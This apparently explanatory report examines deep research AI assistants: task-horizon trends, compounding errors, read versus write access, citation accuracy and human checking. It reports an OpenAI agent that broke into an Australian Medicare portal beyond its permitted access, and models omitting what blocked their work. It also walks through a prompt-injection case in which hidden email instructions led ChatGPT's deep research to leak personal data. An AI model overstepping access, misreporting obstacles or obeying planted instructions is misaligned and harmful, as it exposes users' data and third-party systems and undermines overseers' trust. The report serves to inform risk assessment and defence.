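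*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. It has grown faster since. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours less than three months later, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

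In November 2026 METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's task horizon at about a working week of human work and says the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

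These doublings don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly any harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

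METR's task suite is mostly software work, and an open-ended report depends more on judgement, so a horizon of a working week doesn't mean a deep research assistant can replace a week of an analyst's research. For one part of the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

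Much deep research also wouldn't count as a long task in METR's sense. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out, and it treats searching a huge text for specific facts the same way. The translation table covered 20 countries, and 20 people could have looked up one country each. Filling it in might take one person all afternoon, but most of the work would be short, separate tasks, whereas deciding which market to enter is harder to divide.

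Companies have also begun to measure how often agents succeed at work their own staff delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how coding agents speed up the company's AI research. Without human help, agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. Success varied widely with the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models, according to Udinmwen's TechRadar article on OpenAI's figures (2026).

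METR credits a model with a 50% chance on week-long tasks, while OpenAI's agents fail more than half of tasks that take an afternoon. METR's tasks have mostly been self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, whereas delegated work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% reliability, the horizon based on METR's data is 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI. The exact multiple is uncertain because Naam estimated the METR figures from a general index of model capability, and some of the tasks that staff delegate may be impossible for anyone. Still, buyers should expect an assistant's results on real requests to fall well short of its benchmark horizon. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee on real work tasks at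 the research organisation Epoch AI.

### How errors add up over a long run

The number of decisions matters partly because each one can go wrong. Suppose that every step has a 1% chance of a wrong turn that the system never corrects. The chance p is invented for illustration, and n is the number of steps:

```
P(no uncorrected wrong turn) = (1 − p)^n

n = 20:    0.99^20  = 0.82
n = 100:   0.99^100 = 0.37
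```

So 82% of 20-step runs would finish without an error, but only 37% of 100-step runs would. If each search in Google's estimates counted as one step, 45% of typical runs and 20% of demanding ones would finish without an error.

This calculation assumes that a step's chance of going wrong doesn't depend on the request or on how earlier steps went. In practice, some requests are much harder than others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips decided the outcome, far more tasks should have had mixed results.

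Suppose that half of requests are easy, with a 0.1% chance of a wrong turn per step, and half are hard, with a 1.9% chance. The average is still 1%, but now 53% of 100-step runs have no wrong turns (90% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones). This is better overall than under independence, but someone with a hard request still has only a 15% chance of a clean run and may not know that the request is hard.

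One error can also cause others. If the model misinterprets "mobile penetration" at the start, it may run its next 30 searches on the wrong statistic. Early errors therefore do more damage than late ones, although the 37% stays the same because a run stops being clean at its first uncorrected error.

Self-correction changes the result a great deal. Suppose the system takes a wrong turn at 5% of steps and later corrects some of them:

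| Wrong turns corrected | Uncorrected errors per step | Clean after 20 steps | After 80 | After 100 | After 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% | 2% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | 1% | 82% | 45% | 37% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90% | 67% | 61% | 45% |

A longer run can therefore be more reliable than a shorter one. If a system corrects 80% of its wrong turns, 45% of its 80-step runs end with no wrong turn left uncorrected. If it uses 20 extra steps for checking and so corrects 90%, that share rises to 61%. This fits OpenAI's finding at launch that its model did better the more it browsed.

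But a system can only correct an error it detects. A blocked page is obvious, but nothing later in the translation run was likely to reveal that the European survey answered a different question. More steps won't remove such errors unless some of them check whether the evidence fits the request.

### What the length of a run shows

A faster model works unattended for less time on the same task, but it is no less autonomous. In early 2026 Anthropic released a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If a similar speed-up cut a 20-minute research run to eight minutes, the assistant would still make the same 80 searches and choose the same sources without asking anyone. Someone watching would have less control, because a new search would start every six seconds on average instead of every 15.

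The time a person would need for a task doesn't measure autonomy either, because an assistant can do a long task under close supervision. In September, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled Codex users had given it work that a model estimated would take a person over eight hours, but this figure doesn't measure how often they checked on the work.

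The number of decisions between human inputs comes closest to what Feng and colleagues mean by autonomy. A useful count would include only choices that could change the report's conclusions, such as which survey to trust. It would leave out the steps of a program that always runs the same 80 searches, since the program decides nothing, and minor choices such as which of two copies of an article to use. By that standard, a deep research run is fairly autonomous even if it lasts five minutes, because the model may make several such consequential choices between the plan and the report.

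Elapsed time helps indicate how many chances to intervene a user is likely to miss. Few people will watch a list of searches for 20 minutes, so a mistake in the second minute can go unnoticed and affect the remaining 18.

The 1% example gives a rough idea of how much extra work those missed chances cause. Suppose a person can recognise any wrong turn but looks only at the end of a 100-step run, and starts again whenever there is one. Getting a clean report would take 273 steps on average. If the person looked every 20 steps and repeated only the faulty stretch, it would take 122. These figures assume that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but GPT-5's repeated failures on the same tasks suggest that it often isn't. In that case the person needs to change the instructions, and checking after 20 steps lets them do so before the system runs the other 80.

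The waste on a single report is small, since a typical run on Google's developer product costs only a few dollars. An unsuitable survey could cost the translation app's developer much more if they miss it in the finished report. A shorter run would not have prevented that.

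## What the assistant can change, and whether it can be undone

If the translation app's developer notices the unsuitable survey, they can delete the report and start again. The app isn't on sale in Japan yet, and nobody has spent the marketing budget. The best argument for calling a deep research assistant a tool is that, if it is read-only, its mistakes stay in a document until a person reads it and decides to act.

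An agent with write access may give its user no such chance. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for a later product that could shop and send email, lists buying the wrong product as a possible mistake. By the time the user notices, the shop may have shipped it. A read-only assistant can choose 80 poor search terms and still produce nothing worse than a poor report.

The argument assumes that the run itself affects nobody, and that a person decides what happens afterwards. Neither is always true.

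### How reading can have effects

To read a web page, an assistant sends the page's address to the computer that hosts it. The address can contain search terms or other text, so the assistant gives away a little information whenever it looks something up. This hardly matters for the translation app. But suppose an investment firm uploads a confidential memo about a company it may buy and asks for research on that company's rivals. A search that combined the company's name with a phrase from the memo could reveal to the search provider that a deal was under discussion. The firm couldn't take the query back, even though the assistant had changed nothing.

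Reading also puts some load on websites. OpenAI said at launch that deep research would analyse "hundreds of online sources" for a report, and from April 2025 it allowed Pro subscribers 250 runs a month. At 200 sources a run, a subscriber using the full allowance would generate about 50,000 page requests a month. The number could be lower, because a product may read stored copies of some pages, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a figure. An extra 50,000 requests would have little effect on a large news site, but they might slow a small archive if many users' questions led to it.

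The most serious risk is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or document that an AI system wrongly treats as instructions. The model receives both the user's request and the pages it reads as text, and can't always distinguish the user's instructions from planted ones. According to OpenAI, prompt injection can make an agent leak data, take actions the user didn't intend or give a wrong answer. An assistant with no write access and no private data is mostly safe from the first two, but it can still give a wrong answer. For example, a company might plant instructions on its website to rank its product first, and a user who asked for a comparison might get a biased report that looked normal.

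### A leak from a connected mailbox

In 2025 the security firm Radware found a vulnerability of this kind in ChatGPT's deep research, which by then could search a user's Gmail account. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* explains that an attacker could send the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for research on their inbox, the assistant could follow those instructions and send personal information to a server the attacker controlled, even if the user had never opened the email or clicked on anything.

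Radware reported the problem on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it by early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware saw no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack, and confirmed that the attack no longer works. But Radware told SecurityWeek that it thought a fairly large threat surface remained. It had demonstrated the attack only with Gmail, but said other connected services, such as Google Drive and Dropbox, could expose users in the same way.

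The attack didn't need write access. The assistant read an email and requested a web address, both of which are normal parts of research, and the mailbox didn't change. Read-only access stops an assistant from altering a user's data, but not from leaking it. A leak can also be harder to undo than an alteration, because a company can often restore a damaged file from a backup but can't make a customer's stolen address private again.

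The company might not know about the leak. The assistant ran on OpenAI's servers, so the attack left no evidence on the company's network, according to Radware.

The leak was possible because one run combined private data, text from a stranger and a way to contact outside servers. Removing any one of these would have prevented it. Google lets developers turn off web access and search only their own data, according to Haas and Tadepalli, and OpenAI lets users restrict searches to trusted sites. Turning off the web would make the assistant useless for the translation app's market research, but it might suit a firm that wanted a summary of its own contracts. The firm would still need to check its other connected tools, since one of them could also send data outside.

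### How the products gained the ability to act

At launch, deep research could access only the open web and files the user uploaded. In the announcement, OpenAI anticipated combining it with Operator, an agent that acts for its user. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists mistakes that are "challenging to reverse" among the risks of such an agent.

The combined product, ChatGPT agent, followed on 17 July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), which the company now marks as outdated, suggested asking the product to analyse three competitors and make a slide deck, or to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. The first request is ordinary deep research with slides as the output. The second also starts with research, into recipes and prices, but ends with a purchase. Users chose "agent mode" from a menu to use the browser that could take actions.

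OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In OpenAI's tests, it asked before 91% of relevant actions, which the company considers an underestimate. It asked before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. On sensitive sites, such as email or bank accounts, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

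The model was less reliable at resisting attempts to steal data. In one test of its visual browser, it resisted 78% of attacks aimed at data already in the conversation. In another, where the model would first have had to fetch the data, it resisted 67%. Operator's o3 version did slightly better, with 80% and 75%. These tests covered only the model's own behaviour. OpenAI also used automated monitors and filters, restricted the network requests the agent could send from its terminal, and disabled ChatGPT's memory at launch so that attackers couldn't steal data from it.

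The results on purchases and leaks come from different tests, so they don't show how much more likely a leak was than an unapproved purchase. But asking the user to confirm probably works better for purchases than for leaks, because there is an obvious moment to ask before a purchase. A leak may happen through a page request that looks like any other. If the assistant asked users to approve every page request, most would soon stop reading them.

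In 2026 deep research gained more connectors, which let an assistant reach private data or other software. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Since 10 February 2026, users have been able to connect ChatGPT's deep research to any MCP or app. Google added MCP support to its developer product in April. According to Haas and Tadepalli, support for arbitrary tools turns Deep Research from a "web searcher into an autonomous agent".

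The rest of their sentence, however, is about navigating specialised collections of data. Google was working on connectors with the financial data providers FactSet, S&P Global and PitchBook. With these connectors, the new "autonomous agent" could search more places and give a banker better evidence about a company, but it still only searches and couldn't buy the company.

The word "arbitrary" matters more, because whoever writes a tool decides what it does. One tool might look up a customer's record while another changes it. So whether an assistant has write access depends on which tools someone has connected and what the assistant's maker allows it to do with them.

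### What happens when someone changes one setting

The table below shows how the main risks change with the assistant's access. The model and the user's request stay the same.

| Access | What could go wrong | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public web only | A wrong report, or a search that reveals the user's plans | The user can delete the report but can't take back the search |
| Private files, with web access off | A wrong report, or one that shows private details to the wrong colleague | Only until someone reads it or passes it on |
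| Private files and the public web | A leak to an outside server | No |
| Public web and a tool that edits documents | An unwanted edit | Usually, if the software keeps earlier versions |
| Public web and a tool that sends email | A message to the wrong person | Rarely |
| Public web and a browser that can buy things | An unwanted order | Sometimes, if the shop accepts a cancellation |

Under a test based on write access, like the one in the AI Agent Index, the assistant would count as a tool in the first three rows and probably as an agent in the last three. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a system can act on the world but a poor way to rank risks, because leaking a customer list is much worse than making an unwanted edit that someone can reverse in a minute.

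If the user connects a document editor and the assistant never uses it, the searches and the report could be the same as they would have been without it. A security team should still count every available tool when deciding whether the assistant is an agent, because it has to decide before the run, when a mistake or a prompt injection could still cause the assistant to use the editor. Someone who reviews the log afterwards can say that the assistant only read.

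An organisation that approves "deep research" in general has therefore approved several rows of this table. It would do better to approve a specific set of permissions, such as ChatGPT's deep research with public websites and no connectors, and to review the decision whenever someone wants to add a tool.

### How many actions are irreversible

The best available figure is still from Anthropic's study of agents, in which Claude rated 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's public API as irreversible. Sending an email to a customer would be one example. So most of what agents did in late 2025 and early 2026 was apparently reversible, including much of what they did with write access. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

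The share of runs with an irreversible call can be much higher than 0.8%, because each run makes many calls. If every call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 47% of 80-call runs and 72% of 160-call runs would include at least one.

In practice, irreversible calls are probably concentrated among agents with tools such as email, while a read-only research run should have very few. The calculation shows only that a small share of calls could affect a large share of runs. Anthropic couldn't check whether they do, because it had no reliable way to group the calls into sessions.

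The sample also covers only one company's models, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version of a file. Agents that make many edits count for more in the sample than agents that finish in a few steps. Anthropic couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, so some of the "irreversible" emails may never have reached a customer. Privacy rules prevented its staff from checking Claude's labels against the underlying data.

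In deep research, a page request that leaks private data can look like ordinary reading, so a classifier that judges calls one at a time could easily label it harmless.

The study hints that reading sensitive data can be riskier than taking an action that changes something. Claude also scored the calls for risk from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2. Anthropic treats these scores as rough comparisons and doesn't know whether the trades took place.

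### When a research task led to a break-in

The risks described so far come from access that someone gave the assistant. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access that nobody had given it, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

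The agent also created a small test file on the server, so it did more than read. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, deleted data or kept its access to the server. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in New York on 24 September (*Press conference*, 2026) that investigators didn't believe the agent had accessed any personal information, but were still investigating.

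This incident is only weak evidence about commercial research products. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the unauthorised access happened during training and evaluation. But the incident does show that an agent asked only to gather information may still access things it isn't allowed to. A buyer who needs a read-only assistant should ask what technical controls prevent it from doing more than reading.

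Someone could delete the test file in seconds, but discovering the breach took much longer. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Staff there noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

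The Australian Signals Directorate, which helped investigate the breach, had published guidance in July on using AI agents in cyber defence. ASD (2026) recommends logging what agents do, setting up alerts for unauthorised behaviour, and being able to stop agents and, where necessary, reverse their work. The same precautions make sense for research agents with access to sensitive systems. Logs and alerts matter most when an agent is copying data, because nobody can undo that.

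### Effects that pass through the reader

Even if a run doesn't leak or change anything, its report can cause harm when someone acts on it. OpenAI warned at launch that deep research could state false facts, confuse rumours with authoritative information and sound more certain than it should. If the translation app's developer relied on the "High" rating for Japan, hired a local team and signed a two-year lease, deleting the report wouldn't recover the money spent.

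Someone who calls the assistant a tool can compare it to a wrong map, which may lead a driver down a dead end but isn't an agent. The comparison seems right about who acted, because the developer decided to sign the lease and the assistant had no power to do so. But the safety argument also depends on the person catching the mistake before acting. If the developer can't tell that the rating is wrong, their decision turns a harmless error in a document into an expensive one.

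How hard it is to undo the effects of a wrong report depends on the decision someone bases on it. A developer might release an app in Japan with a small advertising budget and withdraw it after a month if few people downloaded it. An employer might use a similar report to reject a job applicant, who would probably never learn of the error and so couldn't challenge it. The assistant could have the same read-only permissions in both cases.

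The reader may also be another program, such as one that buys shares based on a nightly report. Haas and Tadepalli describe Deep Research's reports as useful on their own and as a "first step in complex, agentic pipelines". In such a pipeline, a mistake by a read-only assistant can lead to a purchase that nobody can cancel.

A person could approve each purchase before the program makes it. Plan approval wouldn't be a good substitute, because the user would approve the plan before the assistant had looked at any companies, and so couldn't catch a wrong recommendation.

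## Whether a person can and does check the report

Having a person approve each purchase protects a firm only if that person can recognise a bad recommendation. The case for calling deep research assistants augmentation tools usually depends on the same ability, because it assumes that someone checks the report against its sources before anyone relies on it. In *Deep Research Agents*, for example, Wong, Ong and colleagues (2026) want medicine to treat these products as "assistive research tools rather than pseudoexperts", and conclude from earlier studies that human oversight remains crucial. How much that oversight achieves depends on how many errors the report contains, how long they take to find, and whether anyone looks for them.

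### How often there is something to catch

Most accuracy studies break a report into single statements and test whether the sources support each one. A statement that fails may still be true, but a reader who followed the citation couldn't confirm it.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine commercial search and deep research products through their public websites. GPT-5 then compared each relevant statement with all the sources the product had listed. In ChatGPT's deep research reports, 12.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source, compared with 53.6% for Gemini and 97.5% for Perplexity. The Perplexity figure is hard to believe, since the same audit rated 58% of Perplexity's citations as accurate. It's also awkward that GPT-5 was the judge and a GPT-5 product came out best. When people repeated 100 of the judgements, their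 answers correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.62.

However, *ReportBench* (2025), which had products write academic surveys, supports the audit's ChatGPT result. The audit found that 79% of ChatGPT's citations backed their statements, and *ReportBench* found the same percentage for OpenAI's deep research. Those deep research reports averaged 88 cited statements, so a typical one would have around 18 that didn't match their source.

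Specialists have found similar problems in their own fields. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment research, readers couldn't verify 10% to 20% of claims from the citations. One report said a British investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives 3 November. Wong and colleagues describe a test in which Keplinger and colleagues asked five deep research products to review dermatology literature. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's product were identifiable and about 70% were completely correct, but more than half of its cited statements contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misreading of the source.

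Newer models haven't removed the problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in a research agent built at the consulting firm PwC. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific facts only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. The test is strict, because a citation at the end of a passage counts for every uncited sentence before it and a fact fails if the judge is unsure. Even so, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that a claim is right.

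Onweller and colleagues also varied how much the agent could search. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI found that its model did better the more it browsed, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Extra browsing may help a model find an answer and also make it more likely to cite the wrong page. Someone who chooses a longer run for reliability may therefore get more citations to check and a higher share of bad ones.

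Some links in the reports are dead. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from 2025 reports and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It found that 13.3% of the links from Gemini's deep research and 3.5% of those from OpenAI's were dead and had no archived copy, which suggests that the models invented most of them. For eight ordinary models with web search, the combined figure was 4.8%.

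A reader who sees only the finished report can't easily tell whether an unsupported statement was invented or its source was lost. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. In the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, 58.7% of the statements that needed a citation were adequately cited, compared with 28.5% in the next and 7.1% in the last. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were hallucinations, meaning that the agent's own material didn't support the statement. Most of the rest were citation errors, for instance where a source got lost as one agent passed its notes to another. In the weakest system, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations.

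Citations can also be partly right, which makes checking slower. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to existing papers in three models' answers to biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the other 15.9%, the model cited the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%.

These rates come from different tasks, products and definitions, so averaging them would be meaningless. Companies have since replaced many of the models, and today's rates may be lower. But none of the studies found errors rare enough for a reader to assume that a long report is error-free.

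### Evidence the report leaves out

A person who opens every link in a report still won't see the sources the model never found. ReportBench compared reports from OpenAI's deep research assistant with published surveys of the same subjects and found that the reports cited about 3% of the surveys' references. Surveys can cite hundreds of papers, so a much shorter report couldn't be expected to match them, but the gap is still large.

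Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025), in *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, made a similar comparison with surveys of language technology for Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya. They rated OpenAI's and Google's products below average at identifying the most valuable research, and found more recent work and broader coverage with an ordinary Google search. The comparison covered only three subjects, and the researchers did the rating themselves. In *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, specialists in eye-based signs of disease elsewhere in the body tested four products on their own field and found that they did not consistently include landmark papers. The specialists worked around this by listing the essential papers in the prompt, which only works for someone who already knows them.

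A report can also omit one side of an argument, even if all its citations are accurate. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked leading questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. ChatGPT's deep research gave only one side in 54.7% of its answers to such questions, and Microsoft Copilot's equivalent did so in 94.8%.

A single report can miss much of what repeated requests would find. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times in April 2026. A typical report cited 79 different pages. A typical pair of reports had one or two pages in common, just over 1% of all the pages they cited between them. About one in eight of the organisations, products, techniques and other names in the pair appeared in both reports. The tenth report still added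 new names. This study tested one prompt on one product, but Romanov and Niederer (2025), in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, also got markedly different reports when they repeated a prompt with tools from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Because the sources overlap so little, someone could verify all 79 in one report and still have little idea what a second run would have found. Both reports could still be right, since different pages can support the same claim. A second run costs a few dollars and may turn up missing evidence, and any conclusion that changes between the two reports deserves a closer look.

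Models don't always explain why something is missing, either. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that in two of its tests the new models failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. If a research assistant didn't mention that a paywall had kept it from reading an important study, the reader might assume that no such study existed.

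| Error | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|
| An invented or dead link | Click it, or have software test it |
| A real page that doesn't support the claim | Read the relevant passage |
| A correct figure that answers a different question | Compare the claim with the original request |
| A missing source or argument | Search again, or ask someone who knows the subject |

Someone checking the European survey in the translation report, for instance, would presumably find the 86% on the page and check no further, unless they also compared the figure with the developer's request.

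### What a check costs

Suppose a report makes 80 cited claims, 8 of which are unsupported, and each claim takes three minutes to check. These numbers are illustrative, but 80 is close to the average in ReportBench, and a 10% error rate is at the low end of what the studies found. Checking all 80 claims would take four hours, which is all the time OpenAI says its researcher saved on the glassy polymers report.

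A reviewer could check a random sample of n claims instead:

```
P(sample includes at least one bad claim) = 1 − C(72, n) / C(80, n)
average number of bad claims in sample    = 8 × n / 80

C(a, b) = the number of ways to choose b items from a
```

| Claims checked | Time | Chance of finding at least one bad claim | Bad claims found, on average | Bad claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 67% | 1 | 7 |
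| 20 | 1 hour | 91% | 2 | 6 |
| 40 | 2 hours | 99.7% | 4 | 4 |
| 80 | 4 hours | 100% | 8 | 0 |

Checking a small sample of claims will often show that a report has problems, but most of them will remain. In half an hour, a reviewer has a 67% chance of finding at least one of the eight unsupported claims, but will on average miss seven of them. Finding no errors in the sample isn't very reassuring either, because a random check of ten claims would find nothing wrong 9% of the time even if 16 of the 80 were unsupported.

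The most uncertain figure is the three minutes per claim. In an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), people who had the full source took an average of 46 seconds to check an answer correctly, but the sources were short popular articles and each was used to check five answers. At that speed, checking 80 claims would take about an hour. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators, graduate students who had used deep research systems before, took about ten minutes per sentence, partly because they also had to classify any error. At that speed, checking the same report would take more than 13 hours.

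Russo, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Carnot* that a serious analyst would have to read through the system's reasoning and perhaps redo parts of the analysis by hand, "negating the benefits of automation". They didn't measure this, and they were introducing a system meant to solve the problem. Their conclusion seems too strong when the reader needs only a few of a report's claims. But it's about right for the four-hour check, unless doing the research by hand would have taken much longer.

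Software can do the easiest part of the checking, which is finding broken links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and looks up dead ones in the Wayback Machine. The share of links that the tool confirmed as broken fell from between 4.9% and 16% to under 1%. The tool doesn't check whether a working page supports the claim. In Onweller and colleagues' results, working links that didn't support the claim were more common than broken ones.

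Better citations would make that part faster too. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that deep research agents link every key claim to the specific evidence for it and show where sources conflict, so that checking long reports is practical. A link to the right paragraph of a 60-page survey could cut a ten-minute check to one minute, though it wouldn't help with missing sources.

### Whether people check, and what they catch

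*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, and 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. One person said they never checked because they used AI to be quick and "that's an extra step". The survey covered AI in general, not deep research, and people may overstate how careful they are.

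Even people whose work depends on references often don't check them. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 researchers said they copied references into their papers without checking them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 77% said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) also didn't routinely pay much attention to checking citations, although some had become warier as AI-generated references spread.

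Surveys can't show whether people who check find the errors, but Irons and colleagues' experiment can. They asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about three popular science articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had planted errors, so that on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group of 54 could open the full article. Another saw the three passages that a search program rated most relevant to the answer. The last group saw a language model's explanation of the answer, written in response to a prompt that told the model to justify it. (For some wrong answers, the model explained why they were wrong instead.)

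| What participants saw | Seconds per answer | Judged correctly | Accepted as correct | Errors caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The estimates of errors caught follow from the figures for accuracy and acceptance:

```
c = share of correct answers that participants accepted
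e = share of wrong answers that participants rejected

accuracy   = 0.7c + 0.3e
acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − e)

so e = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6
```

Participants who read explanations were the fastest, but they were significantly worse at spotting wrong answers than either of the other groups. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but it can hide missed errors, because someone who accepts almost every answer is still right about the 70% that are correct. Participants who read explanations were also just as confident in their judgements as the others, and they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more.

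Retrieved passages worked well overall but may work less well for complicated claims. When an answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. Many claims in a deep research report are summaries of this kind.

The participants were members of the public with no stake in the answers, and the explanations argued for a conclusion. Professionals might do better, as might people who read explanations that give the case for and against. Still, the result is a good reason not to check a report by asking a chatbot to explain why it's right.

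If reviewers of the 80-claim report caught 74% of the bad claims they looked at, a full four-hour check would miss about two of the eight bad claims. A random check of ten claims would have a 55% chance of catching at least one, compared with 67% if reviewers caught every bad claim they looked at. If they relied on explanations and caught only 40%, the full check would miss nearly five, and the ten-claim check would have about a one-in-three chance of catching any.

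Long before chatbots, researchers studying how people work with automated systems distinguished "misuse", relying on a system when it's wrong, from "disuse", rejecting it when it would help. Irons and colleagues use this research to explain their results. In the earlier studies, automating the collection of information often improved people's performance, but automating the decision made people less likely to notice errors and recover from them, because they were less engaged and knew less about the situation. The retrieved passages only collected information, while the explanations also recommended a decision.

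A deep research assistant collects evidence, and in the translation run it also ranked the countries. According to the earlier findings, the ranking is the riskier part for the developer, who hasn't read the sources and has little context for judging it. A report that gave the evidence on each country without ranking the countries might therefore be easier to check well, although the developer would have more work.

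### The Deloitte refund

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report that it had commissioned from Deloitte on part of the welfare system. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the media the report was "full of fabricated references". A corrected version appeared in October. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000.

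The corrected report disclosed that Deloitte had used AI. According to Accounting Times, Deloitte used a set of tools built on GPT-4o, which the department had licensed and hosted on its own Azure cloud service. Because GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model, the same one that couldn't fill in the translation table, the case doesn't show how often a commercial deep research product makes such errors.

In this case, a large consulting firm wrote the report and a government department accepted it, but nobody exposed the references until an outside academic did so after publication. Looking up the titles would have shown that some of the papers didn't exist, so it seems that nobody looked them up, or that nobody acted on the result. The department said that the substance of the report stood and the recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, but readers couldn't tell from the original version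 which of its evidence was real.

Less obvious errors would probably have survived longer. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) points out that invented references are among the easiest AI errors to detect because anyone can look a paper up in an index, whereas no such index exists for factual claims in a policy memo. Fortune (2025) reported in November on a second Deloitte report with invented research, this one for a government in Canada.

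### Whether experts can check selectively

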